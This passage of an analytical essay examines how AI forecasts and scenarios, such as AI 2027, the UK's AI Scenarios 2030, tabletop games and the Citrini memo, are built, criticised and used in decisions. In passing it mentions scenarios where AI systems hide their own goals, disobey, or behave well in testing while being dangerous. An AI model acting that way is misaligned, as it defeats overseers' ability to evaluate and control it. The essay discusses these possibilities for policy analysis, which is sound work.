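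A warning that only a few experts accept will look like one side of a disagreement, even if those few are right. An official who needs to know how likely a catastrophe is will learn only that experts differ, and she can use that to justify almost any policy, including waiting.

### The model behind "AI 2027"

Technical research can also make a forecast more credible even if few people read the research. *AI 2027* came with five research supplements, including a computer model to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's programming far faster and more cheaply than a person. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that many readers seemed to have missed the supplements, which he said turned the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution". Readers who know only that the supplements exist may still trust the scenario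 more because they assume someone else has checked them.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal did check one of them. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40 per cent of the probability. It starts in 2025 with AI that can do 15-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time, using METR's measure. The first doubling of that length takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is

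4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9<sup>*n*−1</sup>) = 45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) months.

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so in the model AI can do infinitely long tasks in less than four years. The starting point has little effect on this result. The table shows how long AI would take to reach tasks that need ten years of human work, at 2,000 hours a year, if nothing else sped up its progress. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, had used ten years as his threshold for a superhuman coder.

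| Length of task AI can do at the start | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| A billionth of 15 minutes | 208 months | 45 months |

Making the first AI a billion times worse delays the result by 11 years on the ordinary curve, but by only eight months on the accelerating one. titotal acknowledged that an accelerating curve might be a usable approximation over a short period. The full model also combined several curves and varied most of their settings. When a Reddit user started the model at 15 nanoseconds, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still 2026.

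The critique also found that although one part of the model was named after a test of AI research skills, the forecasters had themselves chosen the date when AI would master the test, and their published curve implied a different date. A graph that the team used to promote *AI 2027* didn't come from the model. And titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted METR's 11 data points, if one accepted a plausible excuse for ignoring some of them. The curves' predictions for when a superhuman coder would arrive ranged from less than a year away to never.

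Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded several of these points, including the one about the graph, and awarded titotal $500. He defended the use of judgment where data were missing, and argued that theirs was still the least bad model available. He first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly change their median forecast, then corrected this to say that it might. He also said that working on the model had helped move Kokotajlo's estimate later, to 2028, which suggests that the model had some influence on what they believed.

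In the same discussion, Lifland said he hesitated to add a prominent warning that the model depended on the authors' judgment. He feared that some readers would then dismiss the model as useless, though he admitted that he might be rationalising. His dilemma is real, because readers often treat a model as either rigorous or worthless, and an honest description would place this one somewhere in between.

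Others who read the critique drew different conclusions. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed its substance but said it sometimes required too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted much of the critique, and that paper's author had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to roughly zero when trying out the code.

Readers who trusted the forecast because of its graphs should trust it much less after the critique, since the graphs mostly express the forecasters' judgment. The critique gives little reason for doubt to readers who trusted the forecast because experienced people had thought hard about it.

 

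Critics could find the team's error only because the team had published its code. A forecaster who gives only a date leaves critics no reasoning to check, so readers who dismiss forecasters over any discovered error will favour those who show less of their work.

### What speakers stand to gain

Listeners also discount experts who benefit from being believed. The head of an AI company gains from claims that AI will soon be powerful, because such claims attract investors and staff. A safety organisation gains from claims of danger, which bring it donations and influence. A well-known critic gains from dismissing both kinds of claim, because followers who came for scepticism would leave if the critic began to agree.

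The weight a statement deserves depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will transform the economy within ten years. She believes there is a 90 per cent chance that a company's head would predict this if it were true, and a 60 per cent chance if it were false. The ratio is 1.5, so his prediction should raise her estimate only to about 27 per cent. If she instead heard the prediction from an economist with nothing to gain, and thought the chances were 90 and 10 per cent, the ratio would be nine and her estimate should rise from 20 to about 69 per cent.

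People deserve more attention when they say something that hurts their own case. Lifland's admission about the graph is one example, and another is titotal's correction of the critique's mistaken claim that the team had left a figure out of its write-up. Warnings from company leaders are harder to classify. A warning that AI could kill everyone may invite costly regulation, but it also advertises how powerful the product is, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more. Readers can learn more from whether the leader supports a specific measure that would cost his company money.

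### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argued that the people most certain about a technology are those who use knowledge about it without producing it. He had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, where people disagreed about how accurately a missile would hit its target. In his account, those who produce such knowledge know its weaknesses and have doubts. People who distrust the institutions involved, or favour a rival technology, are the least certain of all. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the production of knowledge, the users are at the bottom of a trough.

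*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a post by an academic reading group, objects that the graph mixes up people's distance from the missile tests with their position in a political dispute. Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, preferred bombers, and his doubts about the missiles' accuracy came from his position in that dispute as much as from his distance from the tests.

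The dispute over *AI 2027* fits part of the pattern. Lifland, who built the model, said the public graph was meant to give only a rough sense of it. Alexander, a co-author who hadn't built the model, called the graph "AI 2027's prediction" and plotted new AI systems on it as weak evidence in its favour. Even within one team, the person one step away from the calculations was apparently more certain. Similarly, METR is more cautious about its time-horizon graph than many of the people who share it.

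But distance also helped titotal find errors that the authors had missed. Myanna Lahsen similarly found that people who build climate models are sometimes worse than users at seeing the models' shortcomings, and that it is often hard to tell producers from users. The distinction is also hard to draw among AI researchers, since an engineer may produce an AI system but only use METR's measurements of it.

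If Kokotajlo is right that many employees of AI companies expect something like *AI 2027*, the people closest to the technology aren't especially doubtful either. This doesn't quite contradict MacKenzie, because an engineer who builds AI may be no closer than a historian to producing knowledge about its effects on society in 2035. To test MacKenzie's idea properly, researchers would need to ask people at different distances from the work behind a particular claim, such as METR's figure for one model, how much they trust it, and measure their attitude to AI separately.

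### AI safety as an epistemic community

Experts also learn from one another whom to trust. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined its online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, a student might join a campus group, read the same books as its other members, take a job at an AI company and keep reading research on the community's forums. They argue that properly evaluating the community's claims requires understanding how it combines them with moral convictions.

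An official might hear the same warning from a company researcher, an academic and someone at a think tank, and mistake it for three independent opinions when all three learned it on the same forum. Shared origins don't make a claim wrong, though, since people may also gather around an argument because it is good. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, such as researchers who focus on AI's present harms, so their study can't show that the AI safety community is unusually closed.

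Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. One such strength is having department colleagues who find your starting assumptions strange.

When someone posted the study on LessWrong, where many members of this community write, the replies were about how hard its introduction was to read. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is a more substantial response from within AI safety research. It acknowledges the risk of a "monoculture" and proposes a code of conduct to reduce it. Researchers would have to document their work, share their materials publicly and disclose the results of deliberate attempts to find faults. Outsiders could then check a claim without trusting the person who made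 it.

Publishing a forecast's code makes it possible to check, but somebody still has to do the checking. The *AI 2027* team had published its code, but titotal's critique appeared 11 weeks after the scenario, when almost a million people had already visited the website. A community can also be influential without passing such checks, because the advantages that help it don't require it to be right. According to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), these advantages include access to top decision-makers, respected quantitative data and early influence over the terms of a debate.

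### Two expert panels

Officials often see expert opinion summarized in a single sentence about what "experts" expect, and the word can refer to very different people. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel consists mainly of computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed a different group for Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, part of a project on scenarios for 2035.

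| | Forecasting Research Institute | Brandt and Segal |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Specialists in AI, economics and policy | 362 people, recruited from CFR's members and a network of foreign policy institutes |
| Timing | Repeated surveys of a standing panel | One survey, April to June 2026 |
| Typical question | How likely is a defined event by a given date? | Where will the world be in 2035 on a scale from 0 to 100? |
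| Prominent result | 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it arrives | 54% expect many actors to be able to build the most advanced AI, and 46% expect only a few |

The institute can check its panel's accuracy on questions whose answers will be known within a few years. Checking the accuracy of the CFR survey will be much harder, because its scales don't include exact descriptions of what a 30 or a 70 would look like. A hurried reader could also easily mistake a score of 30 for a 30 per cent probability.

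The CFR respondents weren't typical of people who work on AI. Of those who gave their details, 84 per cent were based in North America, 41 per cent were 65 or older, and 17 per cent worked mainly in AI or computer science. Answers differed greatly by age. Only 32 per cent of the oldest group expected a few actors to keep control of the most advanced AI, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49. If each age group had answered the same way, but a tenth of the respondents had been 65 or older and the rest had been divided equally between the two younger groups, just over 54 per cent would have expected this, reversing the headline result.

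Officials who read only CFR's shorter summary, published in July 2026, would also have seen a stronger claim than the survey supports. The summary reports that more than 70 per cent of respondents consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. In the full results, more than 70 per cent think that an accident or a binding treaty would make AI governance more coherent. Respondents could believe that an accident would have this effect without considering it the most likely trigger.

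Still, a foreign policy expert is a better guide to some questions than a computer scientist. In the CFR survey, 73 per cent of respondents rated their knowledge of international relations or global governance highly, while 39 per cent said the same about technical developments in AI. More than 80 per cent expected the governance of AI to be fragmented in 2035. An official could sensibly give that result more weight than the respondents' answers about who will be able to build the most advanced AI, on which they were split.

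## How scenarios are used inside governments, funders and AI companies

An organisation that has found experts it trusts still has to act on what they tell it. At Shell, this was harder than writing the scenarios. According to Harvard Business Review, the company brought in Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor, to try to get the attention of its most senior executives. Wack (1985) described three attempts in *Scenarios*, and by his account only the last really worked.

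### Shell's three attempts

The 1971 scenarios differed in economic growth, in the taxes that oil-producing countries would charge and in demand for coal and nuclear power. They were consistent and covered a wide range, but Shell's managers couldn't see what to do with them. Unlike many planners in this position, Wack thought the managers could cope with uncertainty, because they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling that might find nothing. They could use geology to judge a drilling site, but the scenarios only listed things that might happen.

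For the 1972 scenarios, Wack's team studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia, for example, would earn more than it could usefully spend if it produced as much as the oil companies hoped, so it would be better off leaving some oil in the ground. The team concluded that a disruption in supply was coming, probably in 1975. Most managers expected the industry to keep expanding, so the team also wrote scenarios in which there was somehow enough oil.

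Wack used one of these, the "three miracles" scenario, to challenge the optimistic forecast his managers already believed, by showing that it required several unlikely things to happen together. Companies would have to make large discoveries everywhere at once. Producing countries would have to happily use up their reserves and let inflation erode the proceeds. And no war or accident could ever create a need for spare capacity. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30 per cent in each oil province. If there were, for illustration, three provinces with independent outcomes, the conjunction rule would put the chance of success in all three at 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent.

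This got top management's attention, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. Wack wrote that studies of the future are less effective than a vacuum cleaner, which he put at about 40 per cent effective, with the rest being heat and noise.

In 1973 the team shifted its aim from writing a good document to changing how managers pictured their own business. It told managers in exploration that they would lose most of their concessions, and those in refining and marketing that their industry was about to become low-growth. For anyone who hoped the disruption would come later, it wrote two "phantom" scenarios with delays of five and 15 years, roughly the time it takes to build an oil facility and to pay for one. Managers could use these to work out how much they would regret preparing too early.

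Wack thought the 1973 scenarios succeeded because they addressed managers' deepest concerns. But the Arab oil embargo began that October, and he admitted that the embargo convinced anyone who still had doubts. His account can't show how much the scenarios achieved, because the embargo would have changed minds even at a company without them. He was also a retired planner who advised other companies on scenarios, so his figure of one third, which counts against his own work, is more credible than his claim of success.

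Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less brilliant but had far more impact, because senior leaders owned them. They add that the leaders' ownership wasn't enough until Shell had trained people and redesigned its planning system. If they are right, someone who publishes an AI scenario can do only part of what it needs to have an impact, however good the scenario is.

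### What changed in the transport workshops

Companies adopted the method long before anyone tested it properly. By 1981, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenarios. More than 30 years later, Phadnis and colleagues could find only three experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgment, all with students. Their own workshops with transport experts, which left average confidence almost unchanged, went as follows:

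1. Each expert said whether the agency should make each of about 15 investments, such as a rail line or a port, and how confident they were.
2. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one scenario, after making sure that every scenario got a similar mix of carriers, planners and others. The experts read it, then discussed in groups what the region would need in that future.
3. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed one to three as wasteful. Then everyone answered the original questions again.
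4. After lunch, the groups compared results across all the scenarios, and everyone answered once more.

At the ocean port, 288 of 404 judgments changed after the morning session. The table shows how many of these became more favourable to the investment.

| How the group rated the investment in its scenario | Changed judgments | Became more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 63% |
| Neither useful nor wasteful | 156 | 48% |
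| Wasteful | 70 | 31% |

The pattern is clear, though about a third of the changes went against it. It is also partly circular, because the experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful. An expert who had just come to favor a rail line would vote it useful and then recommend it. The experts had also spent the morning talking, so the discussion may have changed their minds as much as the scenario did.

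Experts who were certain of a judgment beforehand changed it 37 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for all judgments. Part of the difference may arise because someone who is already certain can't become more confident. But it also fits the evidence that stories and arguments have the most effect on people without a settled view.

The most useful result for AI policy comes from Phadnis and colleagues, who studied a one-day workshop at a federal agency where 27 experts considered contrasting futures. The experts chose between four ways of investing before and after the workshop. The share of choices for the least flexible way, committing to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while the share for the two most flexible ways rose from 20 to 34 per cent. There was no control group, and the questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible, so some experts may simply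 have given the answer the workshop seemed to call for. Phadnis and colleagues also measured recommendations from people who weren't accountable for them, not what the agencies went on to build.

### Testing a policy in five futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) applies the same method to AI for the British government. The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 by choosing five important and very uncertain questions, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. It gave each question two extreme answers, which made 32 possible futures. After it removed the incoherent ones, 13 remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the new edition, the office made job losses a separate, sixth question and rewrote every scenario.

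Officials then ask how a policy would perform in each future. The table illustrates this with a ten-year contract for one American company to supply AI for all public services. Both the contract and the last column are invented.

| Scenario | Britain and the world by 2030 | How the contract does |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI progress slows, adoption is limited and most harms stay contained | Suppliers compete on price, and the government overpays |
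| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and criminals use them | The government pays for something it could run itself |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, people stay involved and allies agree on safety standards | It works well |
| Transformation Economy | Equally capable AI displaces many office workers, and the profits go abroad | Services improve, but the supplier can name its price at renewal |
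| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost everything, the US controls access, and AI systems hide goals of their own | Public services depend on American permission and on systems that may not obey |

An official who did this would probably want a shorter contract with a right to change supplier, which is the kind of flexible option the transport experts moved towards. But flexibility costs money. Suppose the right to change supplier costs £20 million and saves £100 million if the contract goes wrong. It is worth buying if the chance of the contract going wrong is above 20 per cent. The contract goes wrong in four of the five scenarios, but the official can't treat that as an 80 per cent chance, because the experts chose the scenarios for their variety. The office declines to estimate how likely each one is.

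Even the office's lowest capability score describes AI systems substantially better than today's, so a policy that would fail only if AI stopped improving would pass every test.

The office left British government action out of the scenarios so that officials could add their own. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends including the policy from the start. It says that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. This is a harder test, because the writer has to say who carries out the policy and how others respond, but it also gives the writer more freedom to make a favoured policy succeed.

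Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword that the first scenarios have "been used across government to stress test policies". The executive summary says they are in regular demand. Neither gives an example of a policy that changed. This evidence again comes from the planners themselves, and it is less specific than Wack's account, which said what share of Shell had acted.

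The office also describes its scenarios as tools rather than predictions, but one of its key findings is that AI is expected to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth. In Slow Burn, one of the five scenarios, AI adds very little to the economy, so a minister who reads only the summary will take away a forecast that this scenario contradicts.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a workshop co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Canadian officials have therefore taken part in a scenario exercise, but this doesn't show that they used it in a decision. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, tried to add probabilities to scenarios. With the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, it described four possible worlds in 2030 and asked professional forecasters and subject experts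 for estimates, to find the policies that would most reduce the risk.

### Scenarios that branch

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* starts from two main questions: whether AI speeds up its own development, and whether one organisation dominates or many compete. Each of its five scenarios splits into two endings. In "Plateau", AI progress is slowing in 2027 when a fictional company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times more computation than any before it.

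If the training run disappoints, AI shares crash, but useful, cheap and often free AI still spreads through daily life. If it succeeds, a rival soon publishes an equally capable model with safeguards against misuse. Researchers break the safeguards in December 2027, when the model can no longer be recalled, and hackers use the uncensored versions to attack shops, transport networks and local governments.

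An official who supports openly published models can see from this that the effect of her policy depends on a technical result that no government controls. The policy spreads the benefits in one ending and arms the hackers in the other. She could support open models now and agree in advance which test results would make her stop. The point where the outcomes diverge is harder to see in a set of five separate futures.

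The centre also tells policymakers that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". It may well be right, but the scenarios aren't evidence for this, because the centre decided how disruptive to make them.

### Tabletop exercises and the umpire

In a tabletop exercise, officials make the decisions themselves. *Science 2030*, by Brammer, Vora and colleagues, recommends such games partly because policy papers and roundtables are often too slow or vague for a technology that moves this fast. Shahar Avin, a co-author, conceived the best-documented AI game, Intelligence Rising, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

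*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. Every team divides its research effort between lines of AI development and chooges up to two policy actions, such as a new regulation or a cyberattack, without knowing what the others have chosen. An umpire then decides what happens and tells the players. A game takes about four hours and covers 10 to 14 years.

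Other exercises use different formats. RAND developed its "Day After" exercises in the 1990s for nuclear and cyber crises, and has since adapted them to AGI. Participants play senior officials handling a future crisis, then return to the present and discuss what the government should do now to prevent it or prepare for it. In the AI Futures Project's exercises, one participant plays the AI systems.

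The umpire has great power in all these games. In Intelligence Rising, the umpire decides whether a government manages to nationalise a company and how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the umpires also designed the game and push its story in particular directions, intentionally or not.

Their own findings contain an example. They designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. After 43 games, they reported that governments constantly struggle to catch up, and presented this as a lesson for policymakers. Suppose the companies create three new problems each turn and a government can deal with only two. After seven turns, seven problems remain, however well anyone plays. A participant in such a game may leave convinced that governments can't keep up with AI, even though the rules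 made that result inevitable.

The rule may still be realistic. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that governments were slow to regulate cars and social media. But then the evidence is that history, and the games add nothing to it. Players' free choices, such as whether rival teams try to reach an agreement, are more informative, although the umpire has a large say in whether an agreement holds. The players weren't typical officials. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or AI policy or were training to. The umpires filled in a record form for only 17 games, so much of the information about the others comes from memory.

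The same problem can affect people who never played. *AI 2027* drew on such exercises, which makes the scenario sound as if many independent people had tested it. But the group behind the scenario also ran the exercises, so some of what the group learned from the players may have been its own assumptions.

CSER's game *Intelligence Rising* is meant partly to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to policy teams. Acting out a detailed story for four hours could well do that, because detailed stories seem more likely than they are. CSER surveys players before and after, but in early 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues still described the evaluation as forthcoming. Even a large rise in concern would show only that the game persuades people, not that it makes their beliefs more accurate. The closest published measurement is the small pilot in which people imagined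 a crisis between the United States and China.

Longer games may not teach more. In the discussion of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, someone who had played an AI Futures exercise lasting more than six hours thought they had learned about as much from a 90-minute game. In both games, they wished they could trust the simulation more and depend less on the umpire's hurried rulings.

### Open Philanthropy's forecast

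Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, had already made AI risk a priority when it had a member of its own staff, Ajeya Cotra, study in depth when transformative AI might arrive. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft she released in September 2020, Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI system. Her method had four steps:

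1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, by comparing it with biology. The lowest of her six comparisons, or anchors, was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The highest was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10<sup>41</sup>.
2. Give each anchor a weight according to how plausible it seems.
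3. Assume that algorithms improve, chips get cheaper and developers spend more.
4. For each year, work out the probability that the largest affordable training run is big enough.

The weights greatly affect the forecast date. If better algorithms and cheaper chips each halve the cost every two and a half years, close to what Cotra assumed, the cost falls tenfold about every four years. Two people whose estimates of the computation needed differ by a factor of 100,000 would then disagree about the date by about 21 years.

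Cotra estimated a probability of about 15 per cent that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, with a median of about 2050. In 2021 Karnofsky drew on this estimate, surveys of AI researchers and other in-house reports to put the probability at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His figure for 2036 was almost the same as the one he had published in 2016. The research gave him much better reasons for it, but it is hard to say what the organisation did differently as a result, especially since he said the figure hadn't been decisive in 2016.

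In August 2022 Cotra raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 to 35 per cent and moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now thought AI could become transformative by automating AI research, which is largely programming. Suppose the organisation was paying to train students who would be ready to lead research projects in 2036. The chance that they would be ready before transformative AI arrived had fallen from 85 to 65 per cent. That makes faster projects more attractive, but it usually wouldn't justify cancelling the training.

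Yudkowsky attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that machines needn't use computation the way brains do, so the anchors are almost no help in predicting when AGI will come. He also noted that a median 30 years away matched an old joke that AI forecasts always put the breakthrough 30 years off. Karnofsky replied that he used the report only to set rough bounds on the date. This is a fair defence of how he used it, but most people who cited the report quoted the median.

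A more general objection is that a funder shouldn't produce the forecast that justifies its own spending. Open Philanthropy had already committed money and its reputation to AI risk, and Cotra knew what figure her employer had published. This doesn't mean that she slanted her work, and staff could evidently report lower numbers. In 2021 her colleague Tom Davidson used a different method, based on how often ambitious research goals succeed, and put the chance at only 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. But the leadership decided how much weight each report got, and its final figures were much closer to Cotra's.

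Open Philanthropy published the reports, which let outsiders like Yudkowsky criticise them. In 2023 it also offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. One winning essay put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 per cent, by multiplying the probabilities of a series of necessary steps. A prize for criticism is a good sign, but it doesn't commit a funder to act on that criticism. Open Philanthropy would have had a stronger safeguard if it had said, before the research began, which results would lead it to spend more or less on AI.

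### What is known about AI companies

There is little public evidence of how AI companies plan for different futures. Four of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising were for AI companies, and CSER says that it has run the game at leading AI laboratories. Neither fact shows how senior the players were or whether anything changed afterwards.

The clearest public example is Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It describes futures in which making advanced AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, difficult or practically impossible, and explains what the company would try to do in each. In the worst case, Anthropic said its role would be to gather evidence that AI can't be made safe and to raise the alarm. Like the British scenarios, these are used to test a policy, in this case the company's own strategy. But the plan would require the most sacrifice from Anthropic in the worst case, and a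 company can easily publish such a plan years before it has to make that sacrifice. Anthropic would also have to recognise which future it was in, which may be hard if a dangerous system behaves well during testing.

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, imagined a future in which the company had handled advanced AI well and listed what it would have had to get right. He presented this as his own view, so it shows that people inside the company think in scenarios but doesn't show that its leaders use them to make decisions. Companies have also announced pauses and target dates that imply some view of the future, but it is rarely clear from an announcement which forecast or scenario, if any, the company relied on.

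Andersson could challenge Shell's account of events because she had access to its scenario archives decades after the decisions. AI companies' planning papers are still private, and most of what outsiders hear about them comes from the companies or their former employees.

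## When a scenario leads to a decision

Wack could estimate how much of Shell acted on his scenarios, but not how much would have acted without them. Claims that an AI scenario changed a policy or a share price have the same problem. Usually the evidence is that someone important read the scenario and the change came afterwards. Admirers want to give the scenario credit and critics want someone to blame, so neither side has much reason to look for another cause.

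### A test for influence

Anyone who wants to know whether a scenario caused a decision should check five things:

1. Exposure: did the people who decided read the scenario, or hear about it from someone who had?
2. Timing: did they come across it before they made up their minds?
3. Mention: did they cite it as a reason?
4. Rival explanations: what else was pushing them the same way?
5. What would have happened anyway: how likely was the same decision without the scenario?

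An official's exposure to a scenario, the timing of her decision and any mention she makes of the scenario can show that influence was possible, but most claims of influence depend on whether something else better explains the decision. A mention is weaker evidence than it looks, because politicians often cite documents to defend decisions they had already made. Not mentioning a scenario is also weak evidence against influence, since an official may not want to admit that a blog post changed her mind.

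A scenario can have real influence and still be unlikely to have tipped a particular decision. Say a law had a 60 per cent chance of passing without the scenario and a 75 per cent chance with it. If the law passes, the probability that it needed the scenario is

(0.75 − 0.60) / 0.75 = 0.20,

assuming that the scenario couldn't also have sunk the law. Four times out of five, the law would have passed anyway. In practice nobody knows either figure, but a person who says that the scenario "led to" the law is implicitly claiming that the law had little chance without it.

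### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government to explain why belief alone rarely produces a policy. He found that three things develop largely independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often after a crisis. Specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone wants them. The politics change, for example through an election. A new problem or a political change can open a "policy window", a usually brief chance for advocates to bring all three together.

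The main thing a scenario can do is help people see a problem. A senator who finishes *AI 2027* convinced that AI is dangerous still needs a workable proposal, enough votes, and colleagues who have time for it that year. Sometimes people start with a favourite proposal and look for problems to attach it to. Someone who has spent ten years wanting more public spending on computing may welcome a frightening scenario without having learned anything from it.

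Kingdon's account is better at describing decisions afterwards than at predicting them, because one can nearly always find a window when a policy passes and say the window was closed when it fails. It is still useful for working out what was missing when belief did not lead to a decision.

### Vance reads "AI 2027"

On 15 May 2025 the New York Times published Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, in which the columnist Ross Douthat questioned Kokotajlo about the arrival of superintelligence. When Douthat interviewed Vice President Vance later that month, Vance said he hadn't listened to the episode but had read the paper. Few scenario writers get such clear evidence that a senior official has read their work.

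Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He wondered whether China would pause too and, if it didn't, whether Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

People who discussed the interview online drew opposite conclusions. One critic called it a complete failure for *AI 2027*, because the vice president had read a story about losing control of AI and come away worried about China. The critic blamed the story, where a Chinese rival drives much of the plot and only American AI ever turns out to be safe. Others thought the interview was a great success. They argued that Washington had treated every new technology as a contest with China for about a decade, so it was remarkable that a vice president heard the word "pause" and didn't dismiss it.

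The disagreement is about what Vance would have said if he had never read the scenario, and there is some evidence on that. Adamson and Madhani (2025) covered his case against heavy AI regulation in February, two months before *AI 2027* came out. He also appeared on The Glenn Beck Program shortly before the Douthat interview. According to the programme's summary, he set out plans to slash regulation of AI companies and explained why staying ahead of China on AI is "a matter of life and death". *AI 2027* therefore can't be the source of his interest in the race with China. His uncertainty about a pause might be new, but he expressed it only when Douthat asked, and a careful politician would say "I don't know" about any hypothetical crisis.

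No policy that followed can be traced to Vance's reading. The administration's AI Action Plan came out two months later. It opened with the race for global dominance and didn't propose a pause. It did recommend research into understanding and controlling AI systems, but many people had been asking for that. In June 2026, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) said it was still unclear how his thinking would translate into policy. It quoted Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School, who said that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the workforce.

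Kingdon's account fits this case well. Vance had at least heard of the problem, but *AI 2027* deliberately recommended nothing, so he had no proposal to adopt. The politics of 2025 also favoured deregulation. Kokotajlo's group did not publish a full proposal until July 2026, with *AI 2040*.

### The Citrini memo

Investors can act on a scenario much faster than a government, because each can sell without asking anyone. On Sunday 22 February 2026 a small firm, Citrini Research, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the story, AI agents replace office workers, who then spend less. Companies respond by cutting more jobs and buying more AI. Unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38 per cent from its peak. The preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls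 the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and says it should better prepare readers for unlikely but severe losses.

The next day the S&P 500 fell 1 per cent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7 per cent. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

The memo passes the checks on exposure and timing. According to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*, it circulated widely on trading desks over the weekend, and several of the companies it named fell sharply on Monday, including Visa and Mastercard. But investors had plenty of other reasons to sell:

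- President Trump was replacing tariffs that the Supreme Court had just struck down with new ones.
- Share prices were very high compared with companies' earnings.
- Anthropic announced a tool that day for working with COBOL, an old programming language that banks still use. IBM, which sells COBOL systems, fell 13.2 per cent, its worst day since 2000.

IBM is also one of only 30 companies in the Dow, which helps explain why the Dow fell further than the S&P 500. Over the long run, the S&P 500 has fallen by at least 1 per cent on roughly one trading day in ten. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, said only that the memo "may have played a role". He compared the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened Americans who were already uneasy about the economy and the threat of war.

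Comparing the companies in the memo with similar companies that it left out would give a better estimate. If the named companies fell 5 per cent and the others 3 per cent (the numbers are invented), the memo might account for the difference of two percentage points. This estimate would still be rough. Citrini chose companies that looked vulnerable to AI, so they might have fallen further than the others on any day with bad news about AI. Investors who had read about Visa may also have sold its unnamed rivals, in which case the comparison would understate the memo's effect.

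Investors could sell because of the memo without believing it. If they come to think a 38 per cent fall is 2.6 percentage points more likely, and nothing else changes, shares should lose about 1 per cent of their value (0.026 × 38 per cent). This ignores interest rates and investors' dislike of risk, but it shows that share prices can fall because of a scenario that nearly everyone in the market expects not to happen. Some investors may have sold only because they thought other readers would.

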